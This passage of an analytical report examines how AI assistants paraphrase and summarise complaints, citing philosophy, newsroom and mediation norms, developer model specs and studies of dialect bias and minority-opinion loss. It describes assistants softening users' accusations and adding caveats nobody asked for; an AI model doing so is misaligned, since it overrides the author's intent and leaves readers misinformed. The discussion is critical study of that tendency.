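Attribution shows that the second premise is false. The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out in 1965 that a speaker can express the same proposition with or without asserting it. Someone who says "If the landlord was cruel, he should apologise" hasn't called him cruel. Reports work the same way. When an assistant writes "The tenant says that the landlord was cruel", it includes her judgment but asserts only that she made it.

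The argument would also justify leaving out the main point of a speech. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech asking what the Fourth of July meant to an enslaved person. A summary that left out every judgment his contemporaries disputed would omit his condemnation of slavery and report only that he discussed attitudes to a national holiday.

When the tenant asks for help with her own letter, the text doesn't need "the tenant says", because she signs it and the landlord will read every sentence as hers. If the assistant thinks her accusation is unfair, that is a reason to warn her or, in an extreme case, to refuse, but not to weaken the charge without telling her.

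### Selection and repetition

Defenders of the neutral paraphrase can fairly reply that someone who asserts nothing can still take sides by choosing whose judgments to report and how often. If the housing officer's report quotes the charge of cruelty three times and gives the landlord's answer half a line, it favours the tenant, even if the officer attributed every sentence correctly. Similarly, Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that people can deceive in many ways using only true facts.

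Repeating a charge can do harm even when nobody vouches for it. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, headlines that only asked whether someone had done wrong left readers with nearly as bad an impression of the person as headlines that asserted it. Under English defamation law, someone who repeats an allegation can't defend it as true merely by proving that somebody else made it. But publishers who rely on the public-interest defence in the Defamation Act 2013 need not have verified an allegation if it formed part of an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the person accused.

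OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains similarly careful guidance on quotation. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of the harm it does. OpenAI approves an answer that labels the quotation as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, and rejects one that gives the same quotation with only a note about when the slogan was common.

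So people who report a judgment are responsible for more than what they assert. But this doesn't justify a neutral paraphrase, because leaving out the accusation is also a choice, and it favours the landlord. OpenAI accepts a version of this point elsewhere in the same document, where it calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". An officer who worries about giving the charge too much weight can add information instead: "The tenant accuses the landlord of knowingly letting her children breathe mould. He has not replied, and nobody has inspected the flat."

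The case for neutrality is stronger when the assistant chooses what to include. When it summarizes a single tenant's letter, the tenant has already made that choice, so there is little to balance. But when it condenses four hundred letters, or answers a question about a landlord from whatever it finds online, it decides whose accusations the reader sees. In those cases the assistant should be neutral in how much space it gives each side's judgments and faithful in how it words them.

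### What editors, reporters, mediators and interpreters owe

Several professions have long had rules for passing on other people's words. The rules differ largely because they protect different people.

*WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, reproduces much of the site's "neutral point of view" policy in its instructions to models. The policy says editors should describe disputes "but not engage in them". They should not present opinions as facts or facts as opinions. Neutrality doesn't mean excluding points of view. In one of the policy's examples, an editor should not write that genocide is evil, but may report that a named person has described it as the epitome of human evil.

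This policy mainly protects readers, who don't know which anonymous editor wrote a sentence or what that editor believes. It also protects people with minority views, since editors must give each significant view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. It doesn't protect an editor's own prose. Wikipedia contributors let others rewrite their work, so another editor may delete the word "cruel". An assistant that edits the tenant's letter by Wikipedia's standards treats her complaint as an encyclopedia entry, although she has given nobody that permission.

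News agencies have to consider their readers, the people they describe and the safety of their reporters. Under the Reuters handbook, journalists don't call a specific group or event "terrorist" in the agency's own voice. They keep the word when they quote someone who used it, and in indirect speech they must make clear that the word is the source's. Reuters insisted on the same distinction in 2004, after newspapers owned by the Canadian company CanWest had been inserting "terrorist" into its reports. David Schlesinger, a senior Reuters editor, objected that CanWest could make that judgment, but not under a Reuters reporter's name. He also feared that the changes could put reporters in danger.

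In 2019 the Associated Press told its journalists not to use euphemisms such as "racially charged" when "racist" truly applies. They are to consider whether the statement or action fits the definition, which doesn't require knowing anyone's motive, and should generally avoid calling a person a racist. Readers then get a clear description of what was said or done, and the accused is spared a label that goes beyond the evidence. Under this guidance, the milder word is sometimes less accurate, even when reporters write in their own voice.

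Mediators deliberately soften what people say, a practice they call reframing. When a tenant says of her landlord, "He's a liar and he let my children get ill," a mediator might answer, "You need to be able to trust what he tells you about the flat." This turns an accusation about the past into a need that the landlord could meet. Mediators' professional standards require impartiality, and a mediator who repeated "liar" to the landlord might seem to endorse it. Reframing protects the negotiation, and through it both parties. Calmer wording may or may not serve an author outside mediation. In mediation, the tenant is in the room, so she hears the new version and can say, "No, I want him to admit that he lied." She has no such chance when an assistant reframes her letter for a housing officer.

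Some mediators reject reframing even during mediation. *The Promise of Mediation*, by Robert Bush and Joseph Folger, recommends reflecting a person's statement back in words close to the original, including the harsh ones, so that the speaker can hear it and decide whether to stand by it.

Court interpreters show most clearly that someone can be neutral and faithful at once. In US federal courts they must be impartial, and they must also convey everything a witness says at the same level of language, without additions or omissions. If the witness calls the defendant a murderer, the interpreter says "murderer", and nobody in the courtroom thinks the interpreter has accused anyone. Faithful interpretation protects both the witness, who needs the court to hear her evidence, and the defendant, who needs to know exactly what to answer. An assistant that translates the tenant's letter is in much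 the same position. If it summarises the letter instead, it can't include everything, but it can word what it keeps as faithfully as an interpreter would.

### Models applying Wikipedia's policy

To follow both norms, an assistant has to recognise whose judgment a sentence expresses. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested a skill close to this in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, using pairs of passages from Wikipedia's editing history between 2004 and 2019. Each pair contained a passage that an editor had flagged as biased and the editor's correction. The models were versions from 2023 and early 2024, several generations behind the assistants of late 2026.

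To test detection, the researchers gave each model 300 passages, half of them biased, and asked it to label each as biased or neutral. The labels were correct 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination of model and instructions reached about 64%. Giving the models Wikipedia's definition of neutrality or ten examples of editors' decisions made no significant difference. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium erred towards calling them neutral. Each model seems to have learned its own idea of neutrality in training, which the instructions barely changed. The task is also hard for people, who in an earlier study picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time.

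The models made one mistake that is especially relevant to the tenant's letter. They flagged as biased a passage reporting that an advertisement had called President Obama a "hypocrite" for not supporting armed guards in schools while his own children had armed protection. The editor had attributed the word to the advertisement, as the policy allows, but GPT-4 labeled it "an opinion stated as a fact". The models seem to have responded to the word without taking into account who used it. An assistant that made this mistake with "The tenant calls it cruelty" might remove the judgment to comply with a policy that permits it. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe such errors as occasional. They didn't test how the models would rewrite a passage like this one.

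Their rewriting test used 200 passages that editors had flagged. GPT-4 either rewrote each passage directly or first criticised and then revised it, with or without an instruction to change only what was necessary. On average, GPT-4 removed 5.8 words per passage and added 8.0, not counting common words such as "the". The editors had removed 2.4 and added 1.4.

| How GPT-4 worked | Told to change only what was necessary | Share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | Share of GPT-4's removals that the editors also made |
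|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrite | No | 77% | 37% |
| Direct rewrite | Yes | 67% | 47% |
| Criticism, then rewrite | No | 89% | 29% |
| Criticism, then rewrite | Yes | 82% | 36% |

Telling GPT-4 to hold back made its removals more like the editors', but it also missed more of the words they had removed. Even in the most restrained version, the editors had kept over half of the words GPT-4 removed.

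Some of the extra changes took out other people's judgments. One sentence said that, unfortunately, residents of Java rarely used a certain language because they thought it out of date. The only bias the editor objected to was "unfortunately", which expressed the writer's regret. After criticising the passage, GPT-4 also replaced the residents' reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", which removed their opinion of the language.

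Other extra changes were improvements. An article stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions, and the editor changed this to "treats", which is even more confident. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat", which attributes the claim to the clinic.

The researchers also asked 147 people in the United States to compare the rewrites without knowing who had written them. They judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and usually found it more fluent. In a pilot that allowed ties, participants rated the two versions equally neutral in 21% of cases but still preferred GPT-4's. The participants resembled Wikipedia's readers more than its editors. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that RLHF partly explains the result. If so, raters who compare summaries of a complaint might also reward more neutralisation than the task requires.

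In a newer study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), several models rated encyclopedia articles for neutrality using a definition based on Wikipedia's policy. The researchers then removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, and only about 4% switched between positive and negative. As in the older experiment, the definition seems to have had little influence, though it may have matched the standard these models already applied. Ratings of whole articles can't show whether the models would still misread the word "hypocrite" when the text attributes it to a speaker.

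Training a model on editors' decisions seems to work better than describing the policy to it. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), models trained this way have generally detected violations well. Ordinary assistants haven't had that training. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors complained that AI text often breaks the site's policies, and neutrality was among those they mentioned most.

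Some tests might encourage overediting. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), an AI judge checks whether a rewrite has fixed a biased sentence while preserving its factual content. A rewrite fails automatically if it is more than 98% similar to the original, measured by characters, which stops models from scoring well by returning the sentence unchanged. But a model that deleted only "sadly" from a 400-character sentence would also fail, even if that word was the only problem. The judge's instruction to preserve facts also doesn't clearly cover an attributed accusation, so a model could keep every date and room number in a complaint but leave out the accusation.

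### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec of October 2025 distinguishes neutrality from fidelity, although it doesn't use those terms. By default, a model asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, should give relevant context without taking a stance. On sensitive topics it should avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". A summary that attributes the word "cruelty" to the tenant falls under that exception.

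OpenAI also wants its models to take a position on some questions. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that slavery is wrong. The approved answer to a question about Tiananmen Square refers to the "protests and massacre" of 1989 in the model's own voice. A model that changed "massacre" to "incident" when paraphrasing a survivor would describe the event in weaker language than OpenAI wants it to use when speaking for itself.

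Another rule lets a model translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, even if the model would normally have to withhold such content. The model may not add new material of that kind or refine dangerous details. The rule sets no standard for what a paraphrase has to keep, because it is meant to settle when a model may help with such text.

Two further rules come closer to a duty of fidelity. Models must not steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and they must not mislead users or third parties by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding. Both rules seem to forbid a summary that deliberately hides the tenant's accusation from the officer. They apply less clearly to a model that drops the accusation because it habitually writes in a muted register. Such a model isn't trying to steer anyone and may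 not be withholding anything deliberately, but the officer is just as badly informed.

One of OpenAI's approved answers shows how a model's caution can end up in a user's argument. A user asks for a paragraph against "conversion therapy", which aims to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The answer makes the argument, then adds a sentence saying that it criticises the practice and doesn't condemn any religion or group. Many writers would welcome this limit, which the user hadn't asked for, but one who meant to blame the organisations that run such therapy would have to notice the sentence and delete it.

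OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context alone may change a model's tone and style, but only an explicit instruction may override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. If a model treats the word "cruelty" as tone rather than content, the formal setting of a letter to a landlord could therefore be enough for the model to remove it. Most of the philosophical accounts of thick terms count against treating the word as tone.

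OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach. The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a default on following relevant social norms.

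Faithfulness to the user's intent should protect the tenant when she asks for help with her own letter, though the default on social norms could work against her if the model assumes official letters should be restrained. When the housing officer asks for a summary, the officer is the user, so the tenant has less protection. Faithfulness to the officer's intent helps her only if the officer wants to know what she wrote, as most presumably do.

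*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revision that is close to the tenant's case. If a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it should not act as if the user had already made the choice it predicts. A model that followed this passage could ask the tenant whether she really wants to call the landlord cruel, but it would leave the word in unless she chose to remove it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

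When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said it prefers to explain its reasons rather than list rules, because models apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. Claude also uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. A company's policy can therefore shape a model's register without any human rater comparing two letters.

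The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on different sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. A model that applied the preference for neutral terms to everything it wrote would make the tenant's letter neutral too. But the constitution's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. For example, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't count as endorsing it. Likewise, Claude can report what the tenant means by "cruelty" without endorsing the charge. The comparison with other roles is less helpful, because a mediator might reframe her charge, while a judge who summarised her case as "concern about mould" would risk an appeal.

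### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures.

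The neutrality principle doesn't mention paraphrase, but its exception for prompted judgments seems to cover it. When an official pastes a complaint into an assistant and asks for a summary, the judgments in the summary come from the prompt rather than from anything the developer built into the model.

Because the order lists "systemic racism" as an objectionable concept, a cautious vendor might still go further than the order requires and train its model to avoid the phrase altogether. The model might then summarise a complaint about systemic racism in housing as one about unfair treatment. The official reading the summary would not learn that the complainant blames the system as well as one landlord. This is a guess about incentives, but it shows why a neutrality rule needs an explicit exception for reported speech.

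### If full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is impossible even in theory, so no developer can fully meet such a requirement. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Bias enters through the training data, the design of a system and the setting in which people use it.

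In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz illustrates the theoretical difficulty with neutrality. Suppose a country has been selling food to one side in a war and has no dealings with the other. Continuing to sell helps its customer fight, but stopping makes that customer worse off than before. Which policy is neutral depends on what we take as the starting point, and the two sides will choose different ones.

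A general account of the tenant's dispute could start from the landlord's duties, the tenant's injuries or the history of repairs, and each choice gives somebody an advantage. A paraphrase of her letter has a much clearer starting point, which is the letter itself. If the paraphrase is milder than the letter, we can say that the assistant softened it even if we don't agree on a neutral view of landlords.

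Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which apply to single answers, whole systems or the wider range of systems that people can choose from. A model might decline to answer, for example, or present several reasonable views. These methods suit questions that users ask a model, but they can damage a paraphrase. Declining would leave the officer without a summary, and adding the landlord's view to the tenant's letter would make her argue against herself.

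Stray is more optimistic about neutrality. His article appeared a month before the paper by Fisher and colleagues, but it works as a reply because it defines neutrality by a result that researchers could measure. An answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their perspective. Suppose one account of a housing dispute satisfies 80% of tenants and 40% of landlords, and another satisfies 60% of both. The second comes closer to Stray's standard, although the average approval is the same.

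This standard doesn't require a writer to have no viewpoint, so it avoids much of the objection that full neutrality is impossible. Somebody still has to decide which sides count. Religious believers who see supposedly neutral answers as secular, for instance, would want their view counted as a separate side. A survey of tenants and landlords also can't establish whether the landlord knew about the mould.

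Equal approval from both parties would be a poor standard for a paraphrase of one person's letter. The landlord would probably prefer "concern about mould" to "cruelty", and if his approval counted as much as the tenant's, he could get her accusation softened. His view belongs next to hers in the officer's report on the dispute. The tenant, or anyone willing to compare the two texts, should judge whether the summary conveys her letter.

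Complete fidelity is also impossible, because a summary has to leave something out. But an assistant can quote the tenant's most serious sentence and link to the full letter, so the officer can check what the summary omits.

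## How rewriting treats dialect and minority speakers

Researchers have to compare how an assistant summarizes letters from different tenants about the same problem to find out whether it treats some tenants' letters worse than others'. Comparing a single summary with the original letter can only show whether the assistant softened that tenant's accusation.

Flattening is the loss of differences between speakers or groups when an assistant rewrites their texts towards one common style or outlook. Sourati and colleagues describe this trend as a shrinking of linguistic diversity. An assistant may remove the dialect from a tenant's letter, or replace the way she and people like her describe their own lives with an outsider's description. When it condenses hundreds of letters, it may drop a complaint that only a few people make.

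Removing dialect doesn't always weaken moral force. "He has never fixed it" is as strong an accusation against a landlord as "He ain't never fixed it". A summary could also quote a tenant's slang and still leave out what she accuses him of.

### Dialect

Dialect grammar sometimes carries part of the accusation. Suppose a tenant who speaks African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, writes about her landlord, "He BEEN knowing about that leak, and the ceiling be dripping on the kids' beds." The stressed "been" means that he has known for a long time, and "be" means that the ceiling drips regularly. An assistant that takes these for mistakes might write, "He knew about the leak, and the ceiling is dripping on the children's beds." This version omits how long the landlord has known and that the dripping is recurrent. "He has known about the leak for a long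 time, and the ceiling keeps dripping on the children's beds" preserves both points in standard English.

Researchers have not measured how often assistants make this mistake in complaints, but they have studied whether reward models, which score answers during training, favour one variety of English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used automatic rules to translate 1,843 prompts from a standard reward model test, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into African American Language. They gave both versions to 17 reward models. Every model picked the better answer less often in the translated version, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a number. When the question became "What my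 partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the number higher.

The researchers also compared the scores for the same answer in African American Language and mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, even when the user wrote in African American Language. Training an assistant on these scores would teach it to reply to such a user in mainstream English.

The models' low scores may be due more to the translations than to the dialect. When linguistics students who speak African American Language rated texts from one of the translation methods, they gave them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues therefore also tested 2,365 texts that people had written, mostly tweets, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Nine models scored the African American Language versions higher, six scored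 the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also flawed, because the models scored each text as a reply to a user, but no user message came before it.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found evidence against a simple account in which raters dislike the dialect, reward models learn the dislike, and training passes it on to the assistant. If that account were right, we would expect the bias to run in the same direction for every subject, and words typical of the dialect to score badly. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream and dialect versions, each with the same correct answer. On average, the models scored the mainstream version higher for problems about algorithms (by 0.43) but the dialect version higher for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14), with no clear difference for maths. All these effects were small relative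 to the spread of the scores. When the models scored single words or pieces of words without context, they preferred the ones that occurred only in dialect texts.

The bias also changed direction within one family of reward models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model built on a base version of Llama favoured mainstream English by 0.41, but after instruction tuning it favoured dialect by 0.19. A developer couldn't correct the bias by adding a fixed bonus for dialect, because one large enough for algorithm problems would overcorrect for planning.

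Yang's results don't refute those of Mire and colleagues, though, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, while Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer. When an assistant edits a letter, the edited letter is its answer. Neither study ran the experiment that would settle the matter for the tenant, which is to give reward models her letter with two edited versions, one that keeps her dialect and one that doesn't, and see which they score higher.

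Yang found a more consistent disadvantage earlier in training. Nine base models all predicted text in African American Language less well than the matching mainstream text. On average, they gave each piece of the dialect text a probability roughly 1.75 times lower (a gap of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale). A model that assigns a dialect a lower probability is presumably less likely to write it, so an assistant might standardise the tenant's grammar even if no reward model penalised the dialect.

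### A group's own account of its experience

A writer can also lose cultural detail while still drafting. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed.

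The suggestions made Indian and American writers' texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54. They moved Indian writers closer to unaided American writing (a standardised effect of 0.22) more than they moved Americans closer to unaided Indian writing (0.12), although both effects are small. They also made it harder for a program to tell which country a text came from, lowering its accuracy from 90.6% to 83.5%.

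Accuracy fell more in the emails, from 82.9% to 60%. That is barely better than always guessing India, which would have been right 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lighting lamps but ended with family gatherings, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second text is false, but the details at the end are general enough to fit other holidays, such as Christmas.

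None of the four tasks involved a grievance, so the experiment can't show that suggestions weaken accusations. The email task came closest, because the writer asks something of a person with power over them. The model's most common suggestions for it included "finds you well". If a tenant accepts that opening and follows the tone of the next few suggestions, she may never write "That is cruelty". No one could then detect the loss by comparing two texts, because she would have written no blunter draft.

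Some researchers and companies have proposed going beyond rewriting and using language models in place of survey participants. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well this works in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Participants answered questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, some as themselves and others as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then told four models from 2023 to speak as a member of each group, and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

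On the question about life in American society, models speaking as a person with impaired vision were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a white person, so the problem isn't confined to minorities. Asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border, which is what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would say.

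Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so when a text names a group, its author may well be from outside that group. Training also rewards the most probable continuation, which narrows the range of answers. Over 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Wang and colleagues call this narrowing within a group "flattening", a more specific meaning than the word has in this report. When they raised the setting that controls randomness, GPT-4 became incoherent before its opinions were as varied as people's.

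An assistant that summarises a letter has the author's own words, so it has less need to imagine her experience. But Subbiah and colleagues' study of life-story interviews suggests that some of the problem remains. They had models summarise the same interviews with and without the speaker's race and gender in the instructions, and the models picked out different themes. The summary that reported a "hatred for white people" also shifted blame onto the interviewee, by presenting an experience of other people as the interviewee's own failing. That is worse for the speaker than neutralisation, which would have blamed nobody.

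People who ask a model to write on their behalf take a greater risk. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) had models comment on regulations proposed by US federal agencies, then compared the results with public comments. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched anything in the public comments. The models' feedback was more general and lacked arguments from personal experience. Most models agreed most with government bodies, matching up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, matching as few as 26%. Telling a model to adopt a particular persona didn't remove the skew.

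A warehouse worker who asks for "a comment opposing this rule" may therefore get something closer to what his employer's regulator would write than to what his union would. He would do better to write down what happened to him and ask for help with that. His wording may matter too. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions an agency had added to a rule, and in 26% of those cases the agency used the commenter's own words.

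### Minority positions in a summary of many views

Suppose again that a housing association has four hundred letters about damp, and a dozen allege that staff had known for years. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides direct evidence on what happens to minority positions like this one. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives. Many models then summarised each set.

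To score the summaries, the researchers trained a program on the judgments of 3,600 people, each of whom had written an opinion and rated a summary, including on how well it represented that opinion. They tested the program on the judgments of another 900 people. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to 0.8 of a point on the five-point scale the raters used.

The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. They asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans, and they used a program to find opinions with unusual content.

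| How the researchers defined the minority | Question | Gap in representation (0–1) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own view | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Participants' own view | AI | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Unusual content | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual content | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Random selection, for comparison | Both | 0.001–0.002 | about 0.01 |

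The gaps are modest but far larger than the gap for randomly chosen opinions, so they probably aren't just a result of comparing a small group with a large one. Their exact sizes are uncertain because the scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters.

The two definitions identified almost entirely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority held fairly common opinions but expressed them hesitantly, which the researchers suspect is why summaries overlooked them. If they are right, a tenant who writes "I may be wrong, but I think the staff knew" could be left out of the summary because of her tone. The score also measures whether a summary covers an opinion, which is a lower standard than preserving its moral force. The summary "Some tenants mentioned earlier reports of damp" might score quite well for a letter that accuses the staff of a cover-up.

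A summary can also leave out a speaker for reasons unrelated to her opinion. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely the result matched the original. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models favoured late speakers and often left out those in the middle entirely, while GPT-5 treated positions much more evenly. The summaries represented speakers of languages other than English less well and members of left-of-centre parties better.

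Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on their bias towards speeches at certain points in the debate. Having them first summarise each speech separately, listing its issue, position, arguments and proposals, and then combine the summaries reduced that bias. It did not reduce the gaps between languages and parties. A housing association could use the same method on its four hundred letters and add "who the tenant blames, and for what" to the list.

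Many public bodies have a model sort responses into themes and then count them, instead of asking for a prose summary. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food-aid benefits. All four identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93–96% accuracy. But they organised the arguments very differently, with one model finding 137 themes on average and another 237. Some of this difference is only in the labels. Giving the models 17 categories written by experts removed most of the serious disagreement, but Najera and colleagues argue that this suppressed the different readings rather than resolved them.

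Suppose one shopkeeper opposes the rule because new refrigerators are expensive, and another says that officials are punishing poor neighbourhoods that depend on small shops. A table that lists both under "opposed: economic impact" records their positions correctly but reduces the second shopkeeper's accusation to a remark about costs.

Governments already use tools of this kind. The UK Department for Transport, which runs around 55 consultations a year, developed one with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. According to Computer Weekly, the report on that tool warns that a model may do worse on responses "written in poor English" or containing slang. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) gives a reason to expect this but does not measure it. It argues that models learn to summarise largely from news articles and government reports, so they may favour people who already write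 like officials.

The tests that governments publish may not detect the problem. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* describes a Scottish trial in which another tool closely matched human reviewers and had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. That is reassuring about common themes, but if the tool missed six of the dozen letters that accuse the staff, the theme "staff knew for years" would probably stay near the bottom of the ranking, and the ranking would still look correct.

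### What kind of wrong this is

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Her best-known example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. A housing officer who doubts the Chicago tenant because of her grammar does her this kind of injustice. An officer who reads only that she "expresses concern" doesn't, because he can't disbelieve an accusation he doesn't know she made.

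In a 2011 paper, Kristie Dotson used the term testimonial smothering for speakers cutting their own testimony down to what they think the audience is able to hear. They do this because saying more would be risky and because the audience has shown, through harmful ignorance, that it wouldn't understand. A Black tenant who expects officials to hear anger as a threat might delete "cruelty" from a letter before any assistant sees it.

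Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which speakers of African American Language said they switched to mainstream English to get better results from language technology, and found the extra work frustrating. Switching dialect changes the form of what people say, but smothering, in Dotson's sense, concerns the content. The switch would become smothering if speakers also learned to leave out the accusation. Smothering is very hard to study by comparing texts, because the omitted words were never written.

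Quill Kukla's account comes closest to describing what a neutralising paraphrase does. In a 2014 paper, Kukla uses the term "discursive injustice" for cases where a speaker is entitled to perform a speech act and says the right words, but listeners take it as a different and often weaker act because of her social identity. In Kukla's main example, a woman manages a factory floor where nearly all the workers are men. She gives orders in the usual way, but the workers take them as requests, which they feel free to refuse.

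The change from "accuses" to "expresses concern" follows the same pattern. The landlord has to admit an accusation, deny it or offer an excuse, but he can answer a concern with reassurance alone. If the officer's file records that the tenant expressed concern, the officer can thank her for her feedback and consider the matter closed. When she writes again to ask why nobody has answered her accusation, she will seem unreasonable because the file doesn't contain one.

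Kukla holds that how listeners receive an utterance helps determine which act the speaker performed. On this view, within the housing association, the tenant has only expressed a concern. A critic could reply that she accused the landlord when she sent the letter, that the assistant then misreported her, and that any deadline for answering complaints therefore started when her letter arrived. The critic's view seems better for a written complaint, because the letter still exists and anyone can check it, whereas the factory manager has no such record of how she gave her orders.

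An assistant that turns everyone's accusations into concerns wrongs all of them, but not because of who they are. Doing this more often to speakers of a particular dialect, for instance, would be discursive injustice in Kukla's sense, but no study discussed here has tested whether that happens. Equal treatment could still have unequal effects, because a tenant with a solicitor can force the association to read her original letter, while the association may read only the summary if a tenant can't afford a solicitor.

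### The case for standard English

A tenant may have good reasons to want her dialect removed from a letter. Officials may take standard English more seriously, and she needs the ceiling repaired whether or not their prejudice is fair. The American educator Lisa Delpit argued similarly in 1988 that schools should explicitly teach Black children the "codes of power", because people who already know those codes can safely treat them as unimportant. An assistant that writes standard English on request lets the tenant use one of these codes right away.

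In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested how much writing style affects AI decisions on complaints. Language models, told to keep every fact, rewrote real complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. In a final test with 1,000 new complaints, styles that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer did slightly better, but no gap in the share who got money exceeded half a percentage point.

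Individual results were less stable than this suggests. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. For an individual complainant, incidental differences in wording therefore mattered more than sounding educated.

Priest also tested a remedy that defenders of standard English would suggest, having a model rewrite 500 of the complaints in one plain, polite style. The model was told to keep every claim and request at its original strength. With GPT-4o-mini making the decisions, this cut the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between high and low social status by 87%. With another system it reversed two of the gaps, and it didn't make individual decisions more consistent. The test covered only AI decisions about AI-written styles, none of which was specifically African American Language. Priest cites earlier research in which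 language models judged speakers of that dialect more harshly, and human officials may be more prejudiced than the systems in this test.

All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in the relevant facts as to changes in style. For the Chicago tenant, then, fixing the grammar helps little if the rewrite loses the fact that the landlord has known for a long time. A rewrite can lose such a fact even when the instructions forbid it. Two AI auditors checked a sample of Priest's rewrites. One found changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them, and the other found such changes in 11.7%.

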